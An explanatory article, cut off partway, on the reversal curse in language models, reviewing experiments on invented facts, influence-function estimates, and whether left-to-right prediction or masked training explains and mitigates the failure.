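# The Reversal Curse and the One-Way Storage of Facts in Language Models

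## What is the reversal curse?

The reversal curse is a failure of generalization in large language models. A model that has learned a fact from sentences that state it in one order often cannot produce the fact when a question reverses that order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *The Reversal Curse* and gave its usual example. Suppose the training text always puts the name first, as in "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". The model may learn to answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and still fail on "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" In their experiments with invented people, models given the reversed question assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

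Such a fact is usually abbreviated as "A is B", where A is the entity that comes first in the training sentence (here Tereshkova) and B is the one that comes second (the first woman to travel to space). The labels stay the same when the question is reversed. A forward query gives A and asks for B, and a reverse query gives B and asks for A. If the training sentence were "The first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova", the description would be A, the name would be B, and asking for the name would be the forward query. Reversal accuracy is the share of reverse queries a model answers correctly when the facts appeared in its training data only in the forward order.

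Tereshkova is only an illustration. A large model has almost certainly read about her in both orders, which hides the problem. The reversal curse shows up with facts that people rarely write in the reverse order. It has become smaller but has not disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found lower recall on reverse questions in 12 of 13 models, including GPT-5.

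### How a model learns from a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of such predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

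Splitting a probability into a product like this is called a factorization, and this one runs from left to right. The model also generates text from left to right. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the process: the model predicts a token, appends it to the text so far, and predicts again.

At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, computes how a small change to each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) would change the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training on the Tereshkova sentence raises the probability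 of "first" after "Valentina Tereshkova was the", then of "woman" after that, and so on to the end. As *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out, the loss excludes the opening token because nothing comes before it.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer lets each position take in information from other positions, but only from earlier ones in an autoregressive model. The MLP layer processes one position at a time. Its role is less settled, but *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) reports a suggestion that it enriches the vectors with relevant context. For example, at the token "Tereshkova", attention can bring in "Valentina", and the MLP layers can add what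 the model has stored about her from training. Researchers often describe an MLP layer as a store of keys and values, in which the key is the input pattern that triggers a stored association and the value is what the layer outputs.

Language models are first pre-trained on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of documents, and it can use the same next-token loss. Much of the research on the reversal curse relies on fine-tuning because it gives experimenters control. They can invent a composer and a symphony, show the model the pair in only one order, and be confident that pre-training did not supply the other order.

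### The same fact in the prompt

The reversal curse concerns facts that a model stored in its weights during training. A model can also use facts from the prompt, which is the text it reads before it answers (also called the context). If "A is B" is in the prompt, the model can usually answer the reverse question.

Berglund and colleagues checked this with the invented celebrities they had used for fine-tuning. They showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a statement in one order and asked for it in the other. They tested four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with both starting orders. Accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight cases and 96.67% in the eighth, which used the smallest model.

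Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity data or placed the entire dataset in the prompt. The model was nearly perfect on reversals with the data in the prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. The test compared the probability of the right name with that of three wrong ones, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names that had appeared as completions during training, whatever the description. Its score therefore reflects a learned preference for the wrong names as well as the lack of a link from the description to the right one.

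The advantage of the prompt is sometimes smaller. It shrank but did not disappear when Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). They suspect that the made-up words interfere with the model's reasoning over a long prompt. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested counterfactual statements, such as one that makes Paris the capital of England. When the prompt supplied the new fact, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 51.78% of the reverse questions consistently with that fact. The figure is plausibly lower because the new fact conflicts with one already stored in the weights, such as London being the capital of England.

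Even so, these results show that models can use a fact in both directions when it is in the prompt, which rules out the simplest explanation, a general inability to do so. The failure lies in what training stores or in what a question can retrieve. Putting the fact in the prompt does not fix this, because a user who already has the fact does not need to ask for it.

A test can also use free recall, where the model has to produce the answer unaided, or recognition, where it has to pick the answer out when it is shown, as in a multiple-choice question. The difference matters for reverse queries because a multiple-choice version lists A among the options. This puts A back in the prompt, and the model could in principle work forwards from it. Comparing the probabilities of candidate names, as Lampinen and colleagues did, falls in between, because the candidates are fixed but none of them appears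 in the prompt.

### Which facts have a reverse

Before a wrong answer can count as a failure to reverse a fact, there has to be a reversed fact with a right answer. Logic supplies the definition. Write $Rxy$ for "x stands in relation R to y". The inverse relation $R^{-1}$ is then the one that satisfies

$$R^{-1}xy \iff Ryx$$

for every x and y. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, give "part of" and "has part" as an example, and warn against confusing inverse relations with symmetric ones. A symmetric relation is its own inverse: if Ann is Ben's spouse, Ben is Ann's spouse, and the word stays the same. Most relations need a different word for the way back. "A is B", read as a statement of identity, is one of the symmetric cases, so the shorthand is a little misleading about the rest.

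Marriage is also the cleanest test because it is one-to-one. Kurt Gödel used "husband" as his example of a one-one relation in the course published as *Logic Lectures* (2017), though he limited the claim to Christian countries. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) use the same kind of fact. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" should be able to complete "Mary Stone's husband is", and only one completion is right. The descriptions of the invented celebrities are also each meant to fit only one person.

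When a many-to-one relation is reversed, the question can have many right answers. "Where was Simone de Beauvoir born?" has one, but "Who was born in Paris?" has millions, and a model that replies "Voltaire" is correct. A low probability for de Beauvoir wouldn't show that the model has failed, either. If the training text mentioned a thousand natives of Paris equally often, a perfect model of that text would give each of them about one chance in a thousand. Xu and colleagues met this problem with books and authors, since a model asked what Kafka wrote may correctly answer *The Castle* when the tester expected *The Trial*. For such relations they asked only yes-or-no questions that name both entities, which is fairer but tests recognition instead of free recall. One-to-many relations don't have this problem in reverse. Apple developed many products, for example, but "Which company developed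 the iPhone?" has only one right answer.

Some relations can hold in one direction without holding in the other. "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice, and a model that inferred this would be making an error that Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) call over-reversal in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. The statement does imply that Alice is among the people who like Bob, so a fair test question is "Who likes Bob?", provided nobody else in the training data likes him. In general, the test has to invert the relation as well as the order of the names, and the inverted question needs a definite answer.

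*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) makes a broader version of this objection. Berglund and colleagues had argued that "B is A" follows from "A is B" because identity is symmetric. The paper replies that sentences in natural language are rarely symmetric, even if identity is symmetric in logic. Saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness differs in meaning from saying the converse, and "night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. On this view, human writing provides little basis for a model to learn to treat sentences as reversible.

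This objection to the slogan is fair, but it weakens the test much less. Even if reordering a sentence slightly changes its meaning, the training sentence about Tereshkova still establishes who the first woman in space was. Berglund and colleagues give a second argument that does not depend on logic. Writers vary their word order, so a text collection that states a fact in one order is more likely than chance to state it in the other. A good predictor of text should therefore raise the probability of the reversed sentence after training on the original, but the models they fine-tuned did not.

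A proper inversion changes both the order of the entities and the word for the relation, and either change could cause the model to fail. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) separates the two using facts about celebrities and their parents. Going from "A is B's child" to "A's parent is B" changes the relation word but keeps the order, so by the definition above it is still a forward query. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify their questions the same way in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. After "A is the father of B", they count "Who is the son of A?" as a forward question and "Who is the father of B?" as a reverse one, even though the latter reuses the original relation word.

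They trained small models from scratch on invented families and found that accuracy depended on the order of A and B. Accuracy was far lower on reverse queries than on forward ones. Within each order, it was about the same for symmetric relations, which use the same word in both directions, as for inverse pairs such as father and son. They did not measure this gap in models with ordinary pre-training, so the evidence is strongest for their synthetic setting. The result still supports defining the curse by the order of A and B.

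### The proposed explanations

Researchers have offered five explanations, and several of them could be true together.

- The objective: Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, argue that next-token prediction on text where A precedes B fits the probability of B given A, with no assurance about the probability of A given B.
- The gradient: in the simplified transformers that Jeon and colleagues discuss, an update on "A is B" strengthens the weights that lead from A to B and leaves those that lead from B to A unchanged.
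- The subject-keyed lookup: MLP layers may store a fact under a key that its subject triggers, so that the object alone does not call it up.
- Inconsistent concept representations: Wang and Sun conjecture that a transformer represents an entity in one way when it reads about it and in another when it has to predict it, and fails to connect the two.
- Failure of recall: Calderon and colleagues hold that the model has the association in both directions but often cannot produce the answer when the question reverses the order of the training text.

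## What do experiments on invented facts show?

To measure reversal accuracy, researchers need to know in which orders each fact appeared in a model's training data, and for real facts they rarely do. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parent and asked for the child, its accuracy was only 33%. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but could not name her son. This looks like the reversal curse, but nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on. Its correct answers about children may partly come from text that put the parent first, and some of its failures may come from fine-tuning that makes it less likely to reveal information about individuals. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative.

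Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe the same difficulty more generally. A correct answer may only mean that the training data contained the question or an equivalent one, and a wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact properly. They also tested GPT-4, partly by asking it for the sentence before a given sentence in a novel, but offer those results only as illustrations.

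Invented facts remove most of this uncertainty, because the model can have read them only in the experimenter's text. Three papers from August and September 2023 relied on such facts. One fine-tuned existing models, one trained new models from scratch, and one calculated how much a given passage would change a trained model's answers.

### Fine-tuning on invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to make up pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They randomly divided the pairs into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description, and in the second, always after it. In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents. They included 30 paraphrases of each fact for each order in which it appeared, for a total of 3,600 documents of one short sentence each.

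After fine-tuning, the researchers tested the facts that had appeared in only one order, using ten new wordings for each. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. They later repeated the experiment on the smallest GPT-3 model with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, or 40,000 documents in all.

| Data and model | Order in training | Accuracy, trained order | Accuracy, reversed |
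|---|---|---|---|
| 30 facts per group, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 30 facts per group, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 facts per group, GPT-3 with 350 million parameters | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| 100 facts per group, GPT-3 with 350 million parameters | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Name-first facts score low in the trained order partly because the scoring requires a word-for-word match, and a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. This can't explain the zeros for the same facts in reverse order, because there the correct answer is a name.

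Exact matching could miss partial learning, since a model might raise the probability of "Daphne Barrington" a thousandfold and still answer with another name. Another test therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one, for four model sizes with three training runs each. None of the 12 comparisons found a statistically significant difference. Each comparison used only 30 facts, so it could have missed a small effect, but in 11 of the 12 runs the correct name was on average slightly *less* likely than the random one. This may be because the random names came from the fine-tuning data, which included names that the model had learned to produce after a description.

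"The Reversal Curse" describes several attempts to remove the failure. The experiments varied the learning rate and batch size, used models up to 500 times larger than the smallest, and tested Llama-1 as well as GPT-3. The training data included paraphrases because earlier work had found that they help models generalize from a statement. It also included a group of facts stated in both orders, from which a model could have learned that facts tend to appear both ways round. Another experiment used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a set of vectors placed before the text. After prompt tuning on 30 versions of a single fact, Llama-1 was no better at predicting the name from its own description than from an unrelated one.

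The effect extends beyond names and descriptions to instructions. In a separate experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions for answering certain questions. One data set used the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", and the other "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". A typical question asked for the model's favourite childhood book, with *Charlotte's Web* as the prescribed answer. Each data set had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, training also included the question followed by its answer, so the model could learn to follow the instructions. On the other 100, the models scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. The correct answers in the answer-first case were probably luck, because the answers suit their questions and a model that reuses a plausible answer from training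 will sometimes be right.

This design has the advantage of controlling word order, but fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand artificial sentences is a poor imitation of pre-training, as the authors acknowledge. They also note that a negative result is never quite conclusive, because some untried setting might work.

Part of the failure could also arise because the model is unlikely to output certain names at all. If a name always comes first in the training sentences, the model never has to produce it in answer to a description, and the fine-tuned Gemini model of Lampinen and colleagues favoured names it had been trained to produce. For this reason, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) adds training examples to the celebrity data in which the model must output randomly chosen names from the data set without a description, so that every name has some chance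 of appearing as an answer.

### Training from scratch on invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided the problem of studying an already trained model by training small GPT-2-type transformers from scratch. The training text consisted of generated biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had six sentences, one each for the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The person's name always came first, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

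A model's failure on reversed questions is evidence about reversal only if the model can answer the forward ones. Whether models could do so depended on how varied the training biographies were. With a single biography per person, models fine-tuned to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" averaged 9.7% accuracy for people whose questions had been left out of fine-tuning. With five differently worded biographies per person, each with its sentences shuffled, the average rose above 96.6%. The inverse-search test covered models trained on both kinds of text, so the models that failed it include some that had been shown to retrieve the facts when given the name.

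Ten tasks gave some of a person's attributes and asked for the first name or the full name. The models trained on these questions and their answers for half the people, and were tested on the other half. The training half gave them 50,000 people from whom to learn what an inverse question looks like and what sort of answer it needs. The models saw the training questions either in fine-tuning after pre-training or mixed in with the biographies from the start.

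Taken alone, some of the tasks are unfair. The generator had only 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, so a date often fits several of them, although a model that could search in reverse should still be right fairly often. But accuracy was near zero even on a task that gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name. It stayed near zero with the most varied biographies, with Llama and Mistral architectures, with models about 5.5 times larger, and with as many as five million people.

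This design also addresses the concern that the model has not practised giving the names as answers. The biographies use 400 first names, so each belongs to about 250 people, roughly 125 of them in the half with training questions. The model had therefore given every first name as an answer many times, but it could not pick the right one for a particular set of attributes.

Accuracy rose only when attributes came before the name in the training text. In one version, the biography opened with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gave the name in the second sentence. In another, the name came at the end. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the question is no longer an inverse one in these cases, because the text already puts the attribute before the name. The comparison is still a useful control, because it shows that the models could handle the questions and the names, and that the order of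 the training text made the difference.

The order of names and attributes in the text does not seem to fully explain the failures. In some versions of the data, every sentence began with the full name, so from the second sentence onwards an attribute came before a mention of the name. Models trained on those versions failed as well, probably because they could copy the name from the previous sentence instead of working it out from the birth date. If so, putting attributes before the name helps only when the model has to use them to predict the name.

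Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and they attribute this to left-to-right training. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that too little data, too few paraphrases and unfamiliar questions don't explain the failure, within the range they tested. They did not vary the direction of prediction, so the experiment can't isolate it as the cause. The biographies are also far more uniform than real text, which links people to relatives, colleagues and events that might give a model another way to retrieve a name.

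### Estimating what one passage would change

Neither experiment examines the facts that a large model learns from ordinary text during pre-training. In principle, one could add a sentence to the pre-training data, train the model again and see which answers change, but this would take far too much compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the effect of adding a sentence, for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

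The method comes from statistics. Suppose that an extra passage $z_m$ enters the training data with a small weight $\epsilon$. The weights that minimize the training loss, $\theta^\star$, then shift slightly, and for a very small $\epsilon$ they shift at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$ is the gradient of the loss on the extra passage, and $\mathbf{H}$, the Hessian, describes how the overall training loss curves around the current weights. Multiplying by the inverse of $\mathbf{H}$ makes the shift large in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss on the rest of the data, and small in directions where it would raise that loss a lot.

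To find the effect on a particular answer, let $f$ be the log-probability of that answer given its prompt. The influence of the passage on the answer is then

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

The value is positive if the adjustment that makes the passage more probable also makes the answer more probable. It is near zero if the two adjustments are mostly unrelated. For a language model, $\mathbf{H}$ is far too large to invert, and training normally stops before reaching a minimum, so Grosse and colleagues replaced it with a computable approximation. They also included only the weights in the MLP layers.

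The researchers noticed the order effect in real training text. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the first president before Washington's name. That pattern alone could reflect how people write, so the researchers wrote passages about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Without training the model on these passages, they estimated how much training on each would raise the probability of his name after a prompt about the first president of Astrobia.

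Passages that put the office before the name had a high influence even when the wording changed substantially. Passages that put the name first had much less, and deleting the words about the presidency left that influence unchanged. It came from the presence of the string "Zorald Pfaff", not from any link between the man and the office. Seeing the string in training makes it a little more likely in any context. The same pattern appeared for an invented substance called gleem.

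The effect of order also appeared in translation, where there is no single fact to store. For a prompt that asked for an English passage in Mandarin, the most influential training texts mostly had English followed by Mandarin. The authors report that swapping the languages reduced influence by at least a factor of ten. In their printed example, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but a version with the English removed still scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence came from the Mandarin alone.

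This evidence concerns what large models learn from real text in pre-training, which the other two designs do not test. But an influence score only estimates the effect of a small change to a finished model, and nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model to check the estimates. Grosse and colleagues warn that the method may miss more thorough reorganization of the network, through which a model might learn to generalize across word orders. Allen-Zhu and Li partly address this limitation, since their models went through full training and still failed to generalize this way, though on a much smaller scale and with artificial text.

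### Replications and exceptions

Newer models still score near zero on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on 100 random pairings of real first names, such as "The husband of Alice is Bob". The training loss fell to zero, so the model had learned the pairs perfectly in the forward direction. Accuracy on reversed questions, such as who Bob's wife is, stayed at zero, and a version with parents and children gave the same result. Because models can easily produce ordinary names, these results make it less likely that unusual names like Uriah Hawthorne caused the earlier failures.

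One remedy that failed in 2023 was to include some facts in both orders during training. The celebrity data had only 30 such facts, though, and a model might need many more to learn that relations can be reversed. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this by training a small model from scratch on 20,000 facts, made from 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations. The model saw 19,800 of the facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. After next-token training, its reversal accuracy on those 200 was still near zero. Lack of practice with the names can't explain this, because almost every entity also appeared as the answer to other reversed facts. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters failed in the same way on the celebrity data, where half the facts appeared in both orders.

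Lampinen and colleagues, however, found an exception using a data set in which the facts support one another. It describes 110 categories of animals and objects and their properties, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. After fine-tuning on it, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the correct reversal more often than chance, though it did much better with the documents in its prompt.

The authors suspect the model may have found a way round the reversal. Translated back into English, the training text might say that birds include eagles and elsewhere that eagles have wings. A model asked what eagles are could then infer from their wings that they are birds, without reversing the first statement. The scoring may also matter, since the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. When Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same benchmark but required their model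 to produce the answer, it scored near zero after ordinary next-token training, although it was also a different model.

Changes to training can also produce exceptions. Ma and colleagues raised reversal accuracy to about 50% by adding statements that contain no reversed facts, such as one stating that Bob's name is Bob, while keeping left-to-right prediction. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), transformers trained from scratch on invented family trees had to work out "mother" and "father" relations left out of the training text. Their accuracy depended on weight decay, a training setting that pulls the weights towards zero. Allen-Zhu and Li were therefore too quick to rule out exceptions, even for models that read only from left to right.

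## Does the failure follow from predicting text left to right?

Allen-Zhu and Li blamed left-to-right training for the failures they found, but they did not compare it with any other kind of training. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues made that comparison in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) by keeping the facts the same, changing which tokens the model had to predict, and measuring the effect on reverse queries. They also gave a general account of why the choice of tokens should matter.

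The account is easiest to follow for a text of only two tokens, with $x_1$ standing for A and $x_2$ for B. The chain rule of probability gives two ways to write the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,x_2)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

Left-to-right training fits only the first product. Its loss is $-\log p(x_1)-\log p(x_2\mid x_1)$, which has no term for $p(x_1\mid x_2)$, the probability of A given B. A network can therefore minimize this loss and still give a useless answer when the prompt contains B and the correct answer is A.

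A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ possible prediction orders, and each order gives its own factorization. Let $\sigma_0$ be the order used in training. By the definition of Kitouni and colleagues, a model $p_\theta$ suffers from the factorization curse if, for some other order $\sigma$,

$$\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\neq\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)}\mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

Both sides estimate the probability of the same text, so they should be equal. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that they are equal for any true probability distribution and any fixed order. No trained network will match exactly, so the definition, taken literally, covers practically every real model, and the important question is how large the mismatch is.

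The definition also applies beyond reversed sentences. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database of soccer players that lists each name before the player's attributes. A model might reproduce every entry perfectly, yet invent a player when asked for one with a certain position and nationality.

A network can learn to predict text backwards about as well as forwards if it is trained to do so. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained pairs of identical networks with about 405 million parameters, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. The backward loss was higher by 0.76% in English (2.902 against 2.88) and by 2.65% in French. Luo and colleagues criticize how that study handled tokenization, but their own GPT-2 models, trained on neuroscience papers, also did almost equally well in both directions,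 with a small advantage for forward prediction.

### The reverse probability is already implied

There is an obvious objection to this account. The loss has no term for the probability of A given B, but the probabilities that the model does learn already determine it. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(A\mid B)=\frac{p(B\mid A)\,p(A)}{\sum_{A'}p(B\mid A')\,p(A')}$$

where the sum runs over every candidate name $A'$, including the right one.

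Suppose a model is trained on sentences about three invented people, and every sentence puts the name first. Ruth Abara is "the composer of *Winter Harbour*", a description we label B. The training text mentions her less often than the other two people. After training, the model gives B a probability of 0.90 after her name and 0.01 after each of the other names.

| Name | $p(A')$ | $p(B\mid A')$ | Product | $p(A'\mid B)$ |
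|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida Morrow | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Tomas Vell | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Ruth Abara | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.957 |

The products add up to 0.188, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column. Before the model learned the fact, the description had a probability of 0.01 after each of the three names, and the same calculation would have given Abara 0.20. Learning the fact in the forward direction raised the implied reverse probability from 0.20 to about 0.96.

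But the network does not do this calculation when it is given a reverse query. For the input "The composer of *Winter Harbour* is", a single run through the network (a forward pass) produces a probability for each possible next token. Training on name-first sentences never compares that output with the result of Bayes' rule. To get the implied answer, someone would have to run the model forwards on each candidate name, multiply the resulting probability by the probability of the name, and divide by the total for all candidates. This is easy for three names but takes far more computation for 100,000, and it is not feasible without a list of candidates.

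Researchers described this limitation before large language models existed. *Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation* (2016) notes that a network with a fixed prediction order can efficiently compute only a small subset of conditional probabilities. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about language models and fine-tune the models to approximate the answers they can't compute directly.

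A reverse query begins with the description, so it is a different text from the training sentence, not the same sentence with its first part missing. A left-to-right model that has seen only name-first sentences could assign almost no probability to texts that begin with the description, and then predict anything after the description without contradicting its other probabilities. Kitouni and colleagues assume that a reverse query is roughly equivalent to predicting the name last in the original sentence. That seems reasonable for ordinary language, because people state facts in both orders, as Berglund and colleagues argued. But it is an assumption about how people write, and it does not follow from the chain rule alone.

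The left-to-right objective allows the reversal curse but does not entail it. Suppose two models make identical predictions on name-first text, but on the reverse query one gives Abara a probability of 96% and the other gives each of the three names a probability of one third. Both have the same training loss, so the loss cannot determine which of them training produces. That must depend on something else, such as the architecture, the way gradient descent changes the weights, or the rest of the training data.

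The exceptions fit this reading, since Ma and colleagues raised reversal accuracy while keeping left-to-right prediction. Kitouni and colleagues call the curse "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective", but their argument doesn't support a claim that strong.

### Adding the missing predictions

If the failure comes from a missing term in the loss, the natural fix is to add that term. The simplest way would be to train on every sentence twice, once as written and once with its tokens reversed. This works when A is a single token, but most names span several tokens.

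If each word is one token, reversing "Ruth Abara composed *Winter Harbour*" gives "Harbour Winter composed Abara Ruth". From the reversed sentence, the model learns to predict "Abara" from the title, then "Ruth" from the title and "Abara". To answer the reverse query in normal word order, the model must predict "Ruth" from the title alone, then "Abara". Neither the original sentence nor the reversed one trains that first step. Bayes' rule again implies the missing probability, but the network has no training in computing it. Reversing the order of the entities while keeping the words within each name in order avoids the problem, but someone has to identify the names first.

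Masked training looks more promising, because the model learns to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. BERT, the best-known masked model, hides about 15% of the tokens. Kitouni and colleagues identify two weaknesses in any fixed rate. A long name will rarely be hidden completely, so the model can usually predict the hidden part from the part still showing. The model also trains on texts with a fixed share of gaps, whereas in generation it may have to start from a short prompt and fill in everything else.

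A rough calculation shows how much the rate matters. Suppose a name has four tokens, a title has two, and masking hides each token independently. At a rate of 15%, training hides the whole name and leaves the whole title visible about once in 2,700 times ($0.15^4\times0.85^2$). If the rate is instead drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each example, the average is

$$\int_0^1 r^4(1-r)^2\,dr=\frac{1}{105}$$

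so the useful case comes up about 26 times as often.

Drawing the rate at random in this way is called uniform-rate masking. It can produce any split of a text into visible context and hidden tokens, including the splits that correspond to next-token and previous-token prediction. It can also hide a whole name for the model to recover from the text that follows, without anyone having to mark the names beforehand.

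The method is also equivalent to training on every prediction order. Start with the left-to-right loss and average it over all orders $\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})$$

The sum over steps equals $D$ times the average over a randomly chosen step $t$. At that step, $t-1$ tokens are visible, and each of the remaining $D-t+1$ is equally likely to come next. The prediction of the next token can therefore be replaced with the average of the predictions of all the remaining ones:

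$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{D}{D-t+1}\sum_{\tau\in\sigma(\geq t)}\log p(x_\tau\mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\right]$$

In practice, this means showing the model a random number of tokens in random positions and training it to predict all the others. For two tokens, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\big[\log p(x_1)+\log p(x_2)\big]-\tfrac12\big[\log p(x_1\mid x_2)+\log p(x_2\mid x_1)\big]$$

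and the term that was missing from the left-to-right loss, $\log p(x_1\mid x_2)$, now has the same weight as its forward counterpart.

Even masking does not quite reproduce a reverse query. As Jeon and colleagues point out, it trains a model to fill the gap in "[blank] is B", while the query has the form "B is [blank]". Something in the network has to transfer what it learns about the first position to the second. Covering every split also doesn't guarantee that the model sees each one often enough. He, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *DiffER* that random masking can still leave part of a name visible. The masked diffusion model they tested, a large language model trained with this kind of masking, answered 92% of forward queries about parents but only 25% to 47% of reverse ones, depending on the wording.

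### Testing the objectives against each other

Kitouni and colleagues compared four kinds of training: left to right, left to right with token-reversed copies added, masking at a fixed rate, and masking at a uniform rate. Each objective had an architecture suited to it, which could have confounded the comparison, so they also ran all the objectives on the encoder-decoder transformer they used for uniform-rate masking. The results were consistent. All the models generated their answers from left to right at test time, so those trained with masking could not benefit from using a different order.

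The first test used artificial pairs of keys and values. Each key and value was a short string of tokens that appeared in no other pair. The models trained on all the pairs and some of the questions about them, then answered questions that were not in the training data. A forward query gave the key and asked for the value. The second test used biographies of 10,000 invented people, in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li. Its reverse query gave a birth date and asked for the full name. The third test, WikiReversal, used passages from Wikipedia.

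| Test | Training | Forward queries | Reverse queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Keys and values | Left to right, with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% |
| Keys and values | Masking at 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Keys and values | Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 100% |
| Biographies | Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Biographies | Left to right, with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% |
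| Biographies | Masking, best of three fixed rates | 8% | 8% |
| Biographies | Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 68% |
| WikiReversal | Left to right | 14% | 4.3% |
| WikiReversal | Masking at 15% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| WikiReversal | Uniform-rate masking | 11% | 7.9% |

In the task with keys and values, switching from left-to-right training to uniform-rate masking raised reversal accuracy from 0% to 100% with no loss in the forward direction. Adding token-reversed copies of the data did not help. Masking 15% of tokens removed the gap between the directions, as the account predicts, but the model did poorly in both. Kitouni and colleagues also tested single-token keys and values. Uniform-rate masking again reached 100% both ways, while left-to-right training did poorly in reverse, so the length of the names can't be the whole explanation.

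A model could also do well on that test by over-reversal, which means treating every relation as symmetric. To check for this, Kitouni and colleagues built chains of three entities in which A points to B and B points to C. The correct answer is C when the question is what B points to, and A when the question is what points to B. A model that ignores direction has no way to choose between them.

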